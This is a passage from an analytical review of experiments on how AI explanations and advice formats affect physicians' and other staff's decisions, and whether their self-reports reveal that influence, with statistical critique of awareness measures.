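The researchers suggest that non-radiologists are especially swayed by a tool that shows high confidence and a box, while radiologists are especially sceptical of one that shows low confidence and an example image. They may be right, but the example images shown at low confidence also had subtler signs of the disease. We therefore can't tell whether radiologists rejected the advice because of the low number or because the example image was a poor match. The pattern was also only just significant after correction (p = 0.04), so it would be unwise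 to give radiologists and emergency physicians different interfaces based on this result.

### What the design could not show

All the physicians received advice with one explanation or the other. The study therefore doesn't show whether boxes improved on advice alone, example images made it worse, or both. It also doesn't show whether physicians would have done better without AI. The missing comparison with advice alone matters because explanations often make no difference. Among 13 studies of clinicians in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

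In another experiment with the same cases, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*) gave 223 physicians correct advice, sometimes with arrows on the radiograph. Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among physicians who were not radiologists and by 3.4 points among radiologists, though the second figure could be chance. So boxes probably do help when the advice is correct, and the 7.5-point gap is probably not just the result of confusing example images. But because the advice was always correct, the experiment can't show how marks on the image affect physicians when the tool is wrong.

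Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues also did not record what physicians thought before they saw the advice. They made everyone look at the radiograph first, so most physicians had presumably formed some opinion by then. Without a record of those opinions, we cannot count how often a box led a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis, or calculate the two reliance rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

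The explanations were probably better than those of many real tools, because radiologists drew the boxes and chose the example images. A real heat map may spread over half a lung or highlight something irrelevant, and physicians might find it slower to read and easier to dismiss.

The physicians were also early in their careers. Three quarters were residents, and the median time in practice was three years. They took part through a website for a $10 gift card, with no real patient at risk and no queue of other radiographs waiting. This could bias the results in either direction, since physicians may check less carefully when nothing is at stake, but also at the end of a long shift.

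### What the physicians reported

After each case, physicians rated two statements: that the AI's recommendation was useful and that they would consult the tool again. Together the ratings gave a score from −4 to 4. Physicians also reported their confidence in their diagnosis. The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on the score or on confidence.

The physicians' ratings did vary with whether the advice was correct, so they were not giving the same score every time. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than incorrect advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.39 points higher. Physicians in general were also more confident in their diagnosis after correct advice.

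On the other hand, explanation type had an estimated effect of 0.35 points on the usefulness score, almost as large as the 0.39 that the researchers could detect among non-radiologists. The p-value was 0.07 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.37 afterwards. Each physician saw both correct and incorrect advice but only one type of explanation, so the study could detect a difference of that size much more easily for correctness than for explanation type. In the 2023 experiment, where each physician saw some cases with arrows and some without, non-radiologists did rate the advice slightly higher when it came with arrows.

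Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues concluded that the type of explanation affected physicians' performance and trust even when the physicians were not aware of it. They based this on finding clear differences in accuracy and speed, but no significant difference in physicians' ratings of how useful the tool was and how sure they felt. None of the outcome measures recorded whether physicians thought the box or the example image had influenced them, so the lack of awareness is an inference from these ratings.

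## Do other experts' reports match what explanations did to their decisions?

In the radiograph study, the evidence that participants were unaware of the explanations' influence came from group averages. Researchers can also compare each person's report with their behaviour. If doctors know how much an explanation affects them, those who call it useful should be the ones who respond to it. A group at Imperial College London looked for this pattern in two experiments on intensive care. More recent studies have asked clinicians directly how a tool influenced them.

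### Ratings and doses in intensive care

The doctors' task was to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall dangerously low. Doctors raise the pressure with fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and too much or too little of either can be fatal. Nobody knows the best dose for a given patient, so researchers can't easily judge whether a prescription is right, but they can measure whether advice changes it.

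Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed 86 intensive-care doctors patient records on a computer and asked them to choose both doses for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed for 12 patients. The doctor saw some records alone and others with a graph of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, with the doses recommended by an AI system called the AI Clinician, or with those recommended doses and an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for that patient.

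When doctors saw the AI's recommendation, their fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml/h from those of doctors who saw only the record. When they also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 ml/h. For vasopressors, the difference was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute in both conditions. So the advice influenced prescriptions, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so they include some ordinary disagreement between doctors, but that should affect both AI conditions about equally. The explanation also had no detectable effect on speed, as doctors took 79 seconds per case with the recommendation alone and 83 with the explanation.

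The explanation may have given too little information to persuade anyone. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends doses for each group. The explanation listed the patient's five measurements that were closest to the group's average. This shows why the patient was placed in the group, but not why that dose was recommended. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

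Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between these ratings and how closely the doctors had followed the advice that came with explanations. They concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations for clinicians.

The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers measured adherence as the distance between the doctor's dose and the AI's. They recorded no dose before the advice appeared, so they could not calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a doctor moved toward the AI's dose. A doctor who would have chosen a similar dose anyway therefore looks highly adherent. Even when doctors did move, the shift would mostly reflect the recommendation, since the explanation added so little to its effect.

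To show that doctors misjudged the explanation, we would have to compare each doctor's rating with the extra change in her decisions that the explanation caused. Each doctor saw 12 patients across four conditions, so she made an average of only three decisions per condition, far too few to estimate that change. A doctor can also find an explanation useful without following the advice. For example, she might value a list of odd-looking measurements because it warned her off a bad dose.

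As a group, the doctors seem to have judged the explanations' influence about right, if ratings of usefulness are even a rough guide to influence. Trainees rated the explanations 2.22 on average and consultants 1.97, both well below the midpoint of the scale, and the explanations had no measurable effect on doses. The average effect on doses could hide doctors whom the explanations pushed in opposite directions.

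### What physicians looked at, and what they did

The Imperial group next moved the task to a simulation suite with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 physicians. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reported the decisions of all 38 physicians in the same experiment, including those 19, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

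Each physician examined six simulated patients and stated a dose of each drug. A large screen then showed the AI's recommendation and, at the same time, four explanations:

- how much better the AI expected its dose to be than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death
- the five measurements that had counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training.

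The physician could then keep or change her doses. The researchers had made up the recommendations. The advice was safe for four patients, but for two it was an extreme over- or underdose, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 and 75, respectively, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. The researchers attributed the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation itself and saw no sign that the explanations had kept anyone from following bad advice.

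They also cautioned that they had too few physicians to detect a difference in attention to the explanations. The figures of 94 and 75 appear to be averages for each explanation. If so, the four explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or nearly 30%. Physicians may well have looked harder at the explanations when something seemed wrong. Looking harder probably wouldn't have helped much, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

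After the experiment, the physicians rated how useful each explanation had been, and the ratings did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. For example, they rated the explanation that showed past cases 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 3.2 for the explanations overall, yet it drew more gaze relative to the space it occupied than any of the other three. It also contained a lot of text, whereas the explanation that showed the five measurements was mostly graphical. People have to look at text for longer to read it, and they may decide afterwards that it wasn't worth reading. So a physician who looks at an explanation for a long time and then rates it useless may still know exactly how it affected her.

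Festor and colleagues asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases in which physicians asked for a senior opinion, and the 29% does not. Physicians asked for a senior opinion in 36% of safe cases, so the figure for safe recommendations with those cases included must be between 36% and 65%. Physicians clearly distinguished unsafe recommendations from safe ones, though less sharply than the abstract suggests.

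A recommendation can still influence a physician who stops it. Physicians changed their own vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe recommendations were further from normal practice, so even moving slightly towards one could change the dose a lot. In one scenario, unsafe advice clearly shifted doses across the whole group, but the shift seemed to vanish among physicians who had not asked for senior help. The physicians most influenced by the advice therefore apparently knew they were unsure, but may or may not have known that the AI had influenced them.

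The nurse had less success. In one of the two unsafe cases, the researcher playing her made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the recommendation. Only two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

All 38 physicians saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed to their decisions. The 2025 paper also reports no ratings of the explanations to compare with those decisions.

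### Asking about the tool or about the decision

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, varied the format of the advice, not the explanation. Their experiment is still relevant because they asked physicians two very different kinds of question about it.

Researchers recruited 228 critical care physicians in the United States and gave each four to six deliberately difficult sepsis cases. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also treated one case without the AI. Five specialists had scored all the possible treatments for each case in advance, without seeing the AI's output.

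When the AI gave physicians a single recommendation, they chose one of the best available treatments 56.3% of the time. They did so 47.9% of the time when it gave options to consider and 42.9% when it gave options to avoid. Among the formats, only the difference between a single recommendation and options to avoid was statistically significant. Physicians without the AI chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time, and none of the three formats differed reliably from that.

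The recommendations in these difficult cases were often poor. Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen a best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Many instead chose a neighbouring plan, for example by accepting the AI's fluid plan but adjusting the vasopressor. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of decisions were neighbouring plans, compared with 25.5% without the AI, although that increase could be due to chance. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% without the AI to 21.3% with it.

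One case involved a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. A conditional plan, in which physicians would start a vasopressor only if fluid failed, became 24 percentage points more common when they saw the single recommendation. Few physicians treated this case in each format, so the size of the change is uncertain. The AI could not recommend a conditional plan because its model did not include them. A physician who chose that plan could therefore truthfully say that she had not followed the AI, even if its advice had made her reconsider.

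At the end of the survey, physicians rated the tool's usability on five scales. Neither the total score nor any single scale differed significantly between the formats. From these ratings alone, a researcher might have concluded that the format had affected physicians without their noticing, as Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues concluded about radiographs.

But Sivaraman and colleagues also asked physicians after each case whether the AI had influenced their thinking in any of eight specific ways, and these answers did differ between formats. Physicians who saw a single recommendation were more likely to report that it had given them an initial plan, and that it had made them second-guess their own plan (p = 0.019 for both). They also reported more often that it had made them reassess the patient, though that difference could be due to chance. Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them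 think harder about the case, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. One of them felt as though someone was watching and judging her decision.

So whether self-reports reveal an effect depends on the question. A physician can find two tools equally easy to use and still know that one of them changed her mind. The usability questions were also less likely to reveal a difference because each physician saw only one format and couldn't compare it with another. The questions about influence came soon after the decision, when physicians could still remember what they had been thinking. The experiment can't separate the benefit of this timing from that of asking about something more specific.

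It also doesn't show that physicians observed the influence in their own thinking. Anyone could guess that a single recommended treatment is more likely to provide an initial plan than a list of treatments to avoid would be. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, physicians may have arrived at their answers by guessing too. Researchers could test this by showing the three screens to physicians who had not treated the cases and asking them to predict how each one would influence decisions, much as in the experiment with the job applicant's file.

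### Explanations that people valued without acting on them

Conversely, people can praise explanations that make no visible difference to their decisions. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that suggests changes to a ward's shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off on an overstaffed day. The participants were 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. Each considered, in random order, six suggestions without explanations and six with a short reason underneath, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

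In interviews, 11 participants described the explanations as meaningful and useful, and five said the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. Yet participants accepted an average of 4.50 out of six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Their confidence in their decisions was 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without.

The explanations did change where people looked. The median share of fixation time on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that participants used the explanations as reassurance and checked less themselves.

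That is possible, but the explanations also added text to that part of the screen, and reading it would raise that part's share of attention even if people checked the plan as carefully as before. The average times somewhat support the researchers' view. Participants looked at the three main areas of the screen for about 162 seconds in both versions, but with explanations they spent about 20 seconds less on the shift plan. However, these times varied widely between people, and the researchers did not claim a reliable change in them.

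If participants did check less, the explanations influenced them in a way they may not have noticed, because the explanations affected how they reached their decisions but not how many suggestions they accepted. The researchers did not ask participants whether they had checked less. They also did not score the quality of the accepted suggestions, which could have differed even though the totals were equal.

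The favourable self-report comes from the interviews and is weaker evidence than it seems. On standard questionnaires about user experience, trust and explainability, the two versions did not differ significantly. People may be politer about a prototype when they are talking to the team that built it. Three participants had missed the explanations, so they could not have praised them or been influenced by them.

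Another part of the same experiment supports the lesson of the sepsis study. Participants also worked with forecasts of staffing needs, and one version showed an uncertainty band around each forecast. A single question asked how confident people were in the decisions they had just made. Average confidence was 5.00 with the plain forecast and 3.94 with the band, a statistically significant difference. The three long questionnaires about the system again showed no significant difference.

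### When the measure of behaviour depends on noticing

Brown and colleagues come closest to showing that clinicians can accurately report an explanation's influence, since lists of important variables scored highest for both measured and reported influence. But most of the study's measures were self-reports. Clinicians rated how much each type of explanation had increased their trust in the model, helped them understand the model, and influenced them, as well as whether they understood the explanation itself. The only measure of their behavior was the number of changes they made to the rankings.

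The lists scored highest on all of these. For example, on the scale from −2 to 2, clinicians' agreement that an explanation had increased their trust averaged 0.54 for lists, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Unlike the physicians in the radiograph and sepsis studies, each clinician saw every type of explanation, which made the types easier to tell apart.

The behavioural measure also depended on what clinicians noticed. After each explanation, the researchers gave them a form already filled in with their previous ranking and asked them to change it if the explanation had affected which measurements they considered important. A clinician who noticed no effect would presumably have left the ranking alone. The count can therefore capture little beyond the influences clinicians recognised, so its agreement with their ratings is not very surprising. To look for unnoticed influence,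 the researchers would have had to give clinicians a blank form each time and include a group that ranked the measurements again without an explanation.

The task also suited the lists. Each list showed five to seven measurements with their scores, so a clinician could take her top five almost directly from it and would easily remember doing so, but she would have had to translate a counterfactual into a ranking. Nobody diagnosed or treated a patient in this study, so we don't know whether clinicians would report an explanation's influence on those decisions as accurately.

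### The studies compared

All these participants worked in hospitals, and professionals elsewhere may respond differently. Judges are an obvious comparison because courts use computer-generated risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, Dyevre (2026) reports substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary. The available evidence suggests that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If the advice itself barely changes judges' decisions, researchers would need a very large study to detect the effect of adding an explanation, let alone to check judges' own accounts of that effect.

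| Study | Participants | What behaviour showed | What self-report showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2023 | 86 intensive-care doctors | AI advice shifted doses, and the explanation added nothing measurable | Low usefulness ratings, which did not correlate with adherence |
| Nagendran and colleagues, 2024 | 19 intensive-care physicians | More gaze on unsafe advice, with no detectable increase for explanations | Usefulness ratings did not correlate with gaze |
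| Festor and colleagues, 2025 | 38 physicians, including the same 19 | Physicians would have stopped 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe recommendations | No ratings of the explanations reported |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026 | 228 critical care physicians | Better decisions with one recommendation than with options to avoid | No difference in usability, but differences in specific influences |
| Rollwagen and colleagues, 2026 | 16 hospital staff | Gaze moved towards the advice, and acceptance did not change | Praise in interviews, with no difference in questionnaires or confidence |
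| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | 39 nurses and physicians | Lists of important variables changed rankings most | Lists rated most influential |

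## When does a missing self-reported effect show that users were unaware?

A missing self-reported effect shows that users were unaware only if their self-reports would have changed had they been aware. That depends on what researchers asked, when they asked it, whether users had anything to compare, and how small a change the ratings could detect. The chest radiograph study did not meet these conditions. Its evidence that physicians were unaware was that the type of explanation changed their accuracy and speed but did not significantly change their ratings.

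### What the ratings could reveal

The physicians rated the tool's usefulness and their own confidence, but neither rating measures influence. A physician who knows that a box showed her a hernia she had missed might rate the advice as very useful. Another physician, who reached the same diagnosis with an example image, might give the same rating because the diagnosis was what she needed. Their ratings would match even though the first physician is fully aware of what the box did.

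If physicians with boxes had rated the tool higher, that wouldn't have shown awareness either. They might have liked working with the boxes without realizing that the boxes were changing their diagnoses.

Each physician also saw only one type of explanation, so none of them could report the difference the study found between boxes and example images. Similarly, someone who takes one of two painkillers in a drug trial can say whether her headache went away, but not whether the other pill would have worked faster, and it would be odd to call her unaware of the drug's effect. The physicians could have reported whether the box changed their diagnosis, but nobody asked them.

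The size of the effect makes the ratings even less informative. After correct advice, accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher with boxes, a net gain of about one correct diagnosis in 13. If physicians noticed every time this happened and rated those cases two points higher on the usefulness score, their average rating after correct advice would rise by only 0.15 points (0.075 × 2). Judging by the published p-value, the estimated difference in usefulness had a standard error of roughly 0.19. With that standard error, the study would detect a rise of 0.15 only about 12% of the time, so fully aware physicians could easily have produced the same result.

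### Absence of evidence

The estimated effect of explanation type on usefulness was 0.35 points in favour of boxes, with a standard error of 0.19 and a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.73. The effect was not statistically significant, so zero can't be ruled out. That doesn't show the effect was close to zero, because the top of the interval is nearly twice the difference that correct advice made to non-radiologists' ratings (0.39).

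The correction for multiple comparisons, which raised the p-value from 0.07 to 0.37, also makes it easier to claim that there is no difference. Researchers use such corrections to avoid reporting differences that are due to chance, so the correction is cautious only when the claim is that a difference exists.

The evidence on confidence is somewhat better. The estimated effect of explanation type was 0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.06, while correct advice raised confidence by 0.08 on the same scale. So explanation type probably affected physicians' confidence less than the correctness of the advice did. But a physician's confidence in her diagnosis is even weaker evidence of whether she knows what influenced it.

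Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, showed how a whole field can mistake weak evidence of awareness for evidence of unawareness. They reviewed 73 studies of contextual cuing, in which people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those. Afterwards they take a test of whether they know the repeated arrangements. If they do no better than chance, researchers typically conclude that the learning was unconscious.

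In 78.5% of the tests, people did not do significantly better than chance. But the median test had only 16 participants. When Vadillo and colleagues pooled the 96 results with enough published detail, people did better than chance by about 0.31 standard deviations. A test with 16 people would detect an effect of that size about 21% of the time, almost exactly the share of tests that had detected one. When they pooled only the nonsignificant results, people still did better than chance, by 0.16 standard deviations.

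Sixteen participants is more than the median of ten clinicians in the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. The radiograph study was much larger, but it compared ratings between two separate groups of about 97 and 120 physicians. If each physician's average rating counts as one observation, a comparison between groups that size would detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations only about 31% of the time, even without any correction.

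### How to support a claim of no difference

Researchers who want to show that explanations had no effect on ratings can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the limits this sets. If it does, the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

For the usefulness score, the 90% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.67. The radiograph study would therefore fail the test with limits of ±0.5 and pass with limits of ±0.7. Justifying the wider limits would require arguing that 0.7 points is too small to matter, even though correct advice moved non-radiologists' ratings by only 0.39 points.

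Another method is to calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 3 in favour of "no difference" means the data were three times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. By convention, researchers call 3 substantial support and 10 strong support. In the contextual cuing studies, many results favoured no awareness, but none gave it strong support.

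The Bayes factor depends on how large a difference one would expect if there were one. For the usefulness ratings, if plausible differences follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the factor is about 1.6 in favour of a difference. If the standard deviation is a full point, the factor is close to 1, and the data favour neither hypothesis. These are rough calculations from a published estimate and p-value, but neither supports the claim that explanation type left the ratings unchanged.

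### What the radiograph study still shows

Even if these objections are right, the study still supports a weaker conclusion, that the ratings alone would not have shown the difference in accuracy. This holds whatever the physicians knew about their own decisions, and it is arguably what matters to a designer choosing between boxes and example images.

Still, whether physicians were unaware affects what to do next. If they cannot tell how a box affects their decisions, no questionnaire will reveal the effect, and someone has to measure it from their decisions. If they can tell but nobody has asked, a better question may be enough and would cost far less than an experiment.

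### Criteria for a test of awareness

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four criteria for a good test of awareness:

- Reliability: factors that don't affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look good, should not affect the report.
- Relevance: the question should target only the information that drove the behaviour.
- Immediacy: researchers should ask during the decision, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards.
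- Sensitivity: people should have the best possible chance of retrieving what they know, for example by seeing the same cues again.

The radiograph study did well on immediacy because physicians gave their ratings just after diagnosing each case. It did poorly on relevance because they rated usefulness, not influence. But asking about influence could make their answers less reliable, since radiologists may be less willing to admit that a rectangle on the image changed their minds than to call a tool useful.

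Relevance is also harder to achieve than it looks. Newell and Shanks use this criterion to reinterpret the stocking experiment, in which shoppers preferred the pair on the far right and denied that position had affected them. A shopper might look at the pairs from left to right and switch to each new pair if it seems at least as good as the last. Because the pairs are identical, she would end up with the one on the far right. She would have chosen by comparing quality, just as she says, and position would have mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked.

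A box may work in a similar way. It draws a physician's eye to a faint line on a rib, and she diagnoses a fracture because she sees one there. If a researcher asks whether the box was a reason for her diagnosis, she may say no, and that would accurately describe her reasons. But she would have missed the fracture without the box. She is unaware of its influence only if she doesn't know this, and asking about her reasons won't reveal whether she does.

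Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision-making they reviewed. They also cited research after Nisbett and Wilson's in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. In a published reply, Yeates and colleagues (2014) agreed that research had not shown that an intelligent unconscious makes our decisions for us, but they worried that readers might conclude that unconscious influences never occur. Similarly, the flaws in the radiograph study's test do not show that the physicians *were* aware.

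### Noise can make people look unaware

The intensive-care studies compared each doctor's ratings with her own behaviour and found no correlation. This seems a better test than comparing two groups' averages, but noise can easily distort it.

Statisticians describe the noise in a measure by its reliability, which here means how well the measure agrees with itself when researchers repeat it. A reliability of 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect consistency. Noise in either measure shrinks the correlation between them:

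observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose that doctors' ratings do track an explanation's effect on them, with a true correlation of 0.5. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6 and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.4, the correlation in the data will on average be about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.245. The two studies that looked for such correlations had 86 and 19 participants. Their chances of finding a statistically significant one would have been:

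| Participants | If both measures were perfect | With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | Over 99% | About 62% |
| 19 | About 59% | About 17% |

With the noisy measures, a study would need about 129 doctors to have an 80% chance.

These reliabilities are invented, but 0.4 for behaviour isn't especially pessimistic. Each doctor in the larger study made about three decisions with explanations. If two decisions by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.2, the average of three decisions has a reliability of (3 × 0.2)/(1 + 2 × 0.2), or 0.43.

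Psychologists' tests of awareness are often noisier than this. In *Progressing, not regressing*, Yaron and colleagues (2023) calculated the reliability of the awareness measures in 18 experiments and found that it exceeded 0.7 in only four. *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* reports that it was negative or close to zero in half of the 18.

An unreliable awareness test can make an effect look unconscious, as *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* (Shanks, Malejka and Vadillo, 2021) shows with a pair of experiments on memory suppression. Awareness of briefly flashed shapes had a correlation of −0.09 with the shapes' effect on memory, which seemed to show that the effect was unconscious. But the awareness test had a reliability of only 0.15. After a correction for noise, the data were compatible with any true correlation from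 −1 to 0.47.

Even a very large sample may not show whether users were unaware. Across contextual cuing experiments with more than 1,400 participants, the average correlation between learning and awareness was 0.039. Correcting for noise raised it to 0.104, and the true figure could plausibly have been as high as 0.225. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021) argue in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes* that researchers should expect very low correlations in such data even if true learning and awareness are perfectly related. More reliable measures would help a great deal. In simulations from *Correlation analysis to investigate unconscious mental processes* (Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues, 2021), 300 participants were typically enough to strongly support a true correlation of zero when both measures had reliabilities above 0.65.

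A study can show convincingly that explanations influence people without being able to show whether the people who report being influenced are the ones who were. This can happen because a measure's reliability has no fixed relation to an experiment's power to detect an effect, as De Schryver, Hughes and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable*. For example, if boxes save every physician about four seconds, an experiment can easily detect that average effect but reveal almost nothing about which physicians saved the most time.

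*Regressive research* explains why it is misleading to pick out the physicians who denied any influence and check whether the box influenced them anyway. Suppose that a box changed the diagnoses of 100 out of 200 physicians, that every physician knows whether it changed hers, and that one in five ticks the wrong answer by mistake. Then 100 physicians will deny any influence: 80 whom the box did not influence and 20 whom it did. As a group, they will show a real effect of the box, although they all knew whether it had influenced them. Asking a second time would expose the error, because about 16 of the 20 would now answer correctly.

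### Better questions

The simplest way to improve self-reports is to ask users whether the explanation influenced them, soon after each decision, while showing them the explanation again. Sivaraman and colleagues asked physicians about specific influences after each sepsis case and found differences that did not appear in the physicians' usability ratings.

Research on the Implicit Association Test, which uses the speed of people's responses to measure their attitudes, also shows how much the question matters. Scores on the test correlate only weakly with what people say about the same groups, which is partly why many researchers used to claim that it measured unconscious attitudes. But *Awareness and Calibration* reports that when people were asked to predict their own scores on five of these tests, they did well, with a median within-person correlation of 0.65. Some of that accuracy may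 come from knowing how most people score.

Researchers can also ask users what they would have decided without the explanation. They can't check one physician's answer, but they can check the average against a randomised group that sees only the advice. Suppose 60% of physicians find a fracture with the advice alone, and 75% find it when they also see a box. If 62% of the physicians who saw the box say they would have found the fracture anyway, they recognise 13 of the 15 percentage points that the box added. If 74% say so, they recognise only one. This question also avoids the difficulty about reasons, because a physician can truthfully say she diagnosed what she saw and still admit she would have missed it without the box. However, an accurate average could hide individual errors that cancel out.

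Users who see both types of explanation, as in Brown and colleagues' study, can compare them, but they may also guess the purpose of the experiment and answer accordingly. Newell and Shanks recommend tasks that draw participants' attention away from the hypothesis. One compromise would be to mix boxes and example images without comment and ask about the difference only at the end. Because users would answer less immediately, this question would work best alongside questions about individual cases.

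### Comparing stated and measured influence

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared what people said had helped them with what had changed their ratings for each product. The 278 participants were US internet users, not experts, and the study was about AI-written summaries of customer reviews, not explanations of AI advice. Researchers could still use the same method with physicians.

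Participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they read a description, then either an AI summary or four customer reviews, then whichever they had not yet seen. After every step, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, each on a five-point scale. The researchers measured the summary's influence as the change in rating right after it appeared. They created positive and negative versions by reversing the judgements in Amazon's real summaries, for example by changing a camera's fast autofocus to a slow one.

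Summaries moved people's attitudes by an average of 0.64 points in the direction they implied, and negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Summaries also had more effect when they came before the reviews, whereas the reviews had about the same effect in either position.

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, although the summary had the larger measured influence in about 27–28%. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that people underestimate how much AI summaries affect them.

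The participants did have some awareness of what influenced them, though. Their rankings matched the more influential source in about two-thirds of cases. Sources they ranked higher also tended to influence them more, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.25 for both summaries and reviews.

The size of the gap is uncertain. In a separate count, people ranked the summary below the reviews in about 28% of cases even though it had influenced them more. If both counts covered the same cases, hardly anyone would have correctly ranked an influential summary above the reviews, which doesn't fit the other figures. Wang and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Depending on the condition, 23% to 60% of ratings didn't change, so many cases had little influence to compare.

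A deeper problem is that a source can be helpful without changing a rating. Suppose someone reads a summary and raises her rating from 3 to 4, then reads reviews that agree with the summary and keeps her rating at 4. The measured influence is one point for the summary and zero for the reviews. But the reviews might have moved her rating as much if she had read them first, and she might have gone back to 3 if they had disagreed with the summary. She could therefore rank the reviews as more helpful without being mistaken. A version for physicians should ask which source changed their minds most, and researchers should compare the answers separately for each order.

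### Doctors can recognise habits that they struggle to describe

Long before AI explanations existed, psychologists were comparing what experts said influenced their judgements with what measurably did. In a typical study, an expert judges many cases that differ in a few details, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. The researchers use a statistical model to estimate how much weight each detail carried in her judgements. The expert then says how much weight she thinks she gave each detail, perhaps by dividing 100 points among them.

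The weights people say they give to different factors often disagree with the weights inferred from their judgments. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation between the two sets of weights was only 0.34. Experts also tend to overstate their use of minor details and understate their reliance on major ones.

Reilly and Doherty instead showed people several sets of weights and asked them to pick out their own. People did much better at this than their stated weights would have suggested. Harries and colleagues later repeated the test with general practitioners. The doctors had decided whether to prescribe treatments such as cholesterol-lowering drugs for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 details. Ten months after making these decisions, each doctor chose, from 12 bar charts of different doctors' fitted weights, the three that seemed closest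 to their own. The doctors' choices included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

At least part of the apparent lack of insight came from how researchers had asked. A doctor states her weights once, after a long series of judgements, while the model's weights are estimated from all of them. She may also treat two details as interchangeable. If she sometimes relies on a patient's body weight and sometimes on blood pressure, she can truthfully call both very important, but each will get only a moderate weight in the model.

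But 48% is far from perfect. In Reilly and Doherty's studies, the fitted weights also predicted new judgements better than the stated weights in nearly every case, so the stated weights did leave something out. Asking more often may help. Lagnado and colleagues had novices rate how much they had relied on each detail after every judgement. These ratings agreed well with the fitted weights, and providing them did not change how accurate the judgements were.

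Researchers could apply the same method to AI explanations by treating the explanation as one more detail of the case. They would estimate how far a box moves each physician towards the advice, then ask her to pick out her own pattern from among her colleagues' patterns. A physician who can't quantify how much boxes sway her might still recognise that pattern. The experiment would need far more than eight radiographs per physician, probably closer to the 130 patients that the general practitioners judged, and some radiographs would need to have no box.

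## Which features of an explanation change decisions, and by what route?

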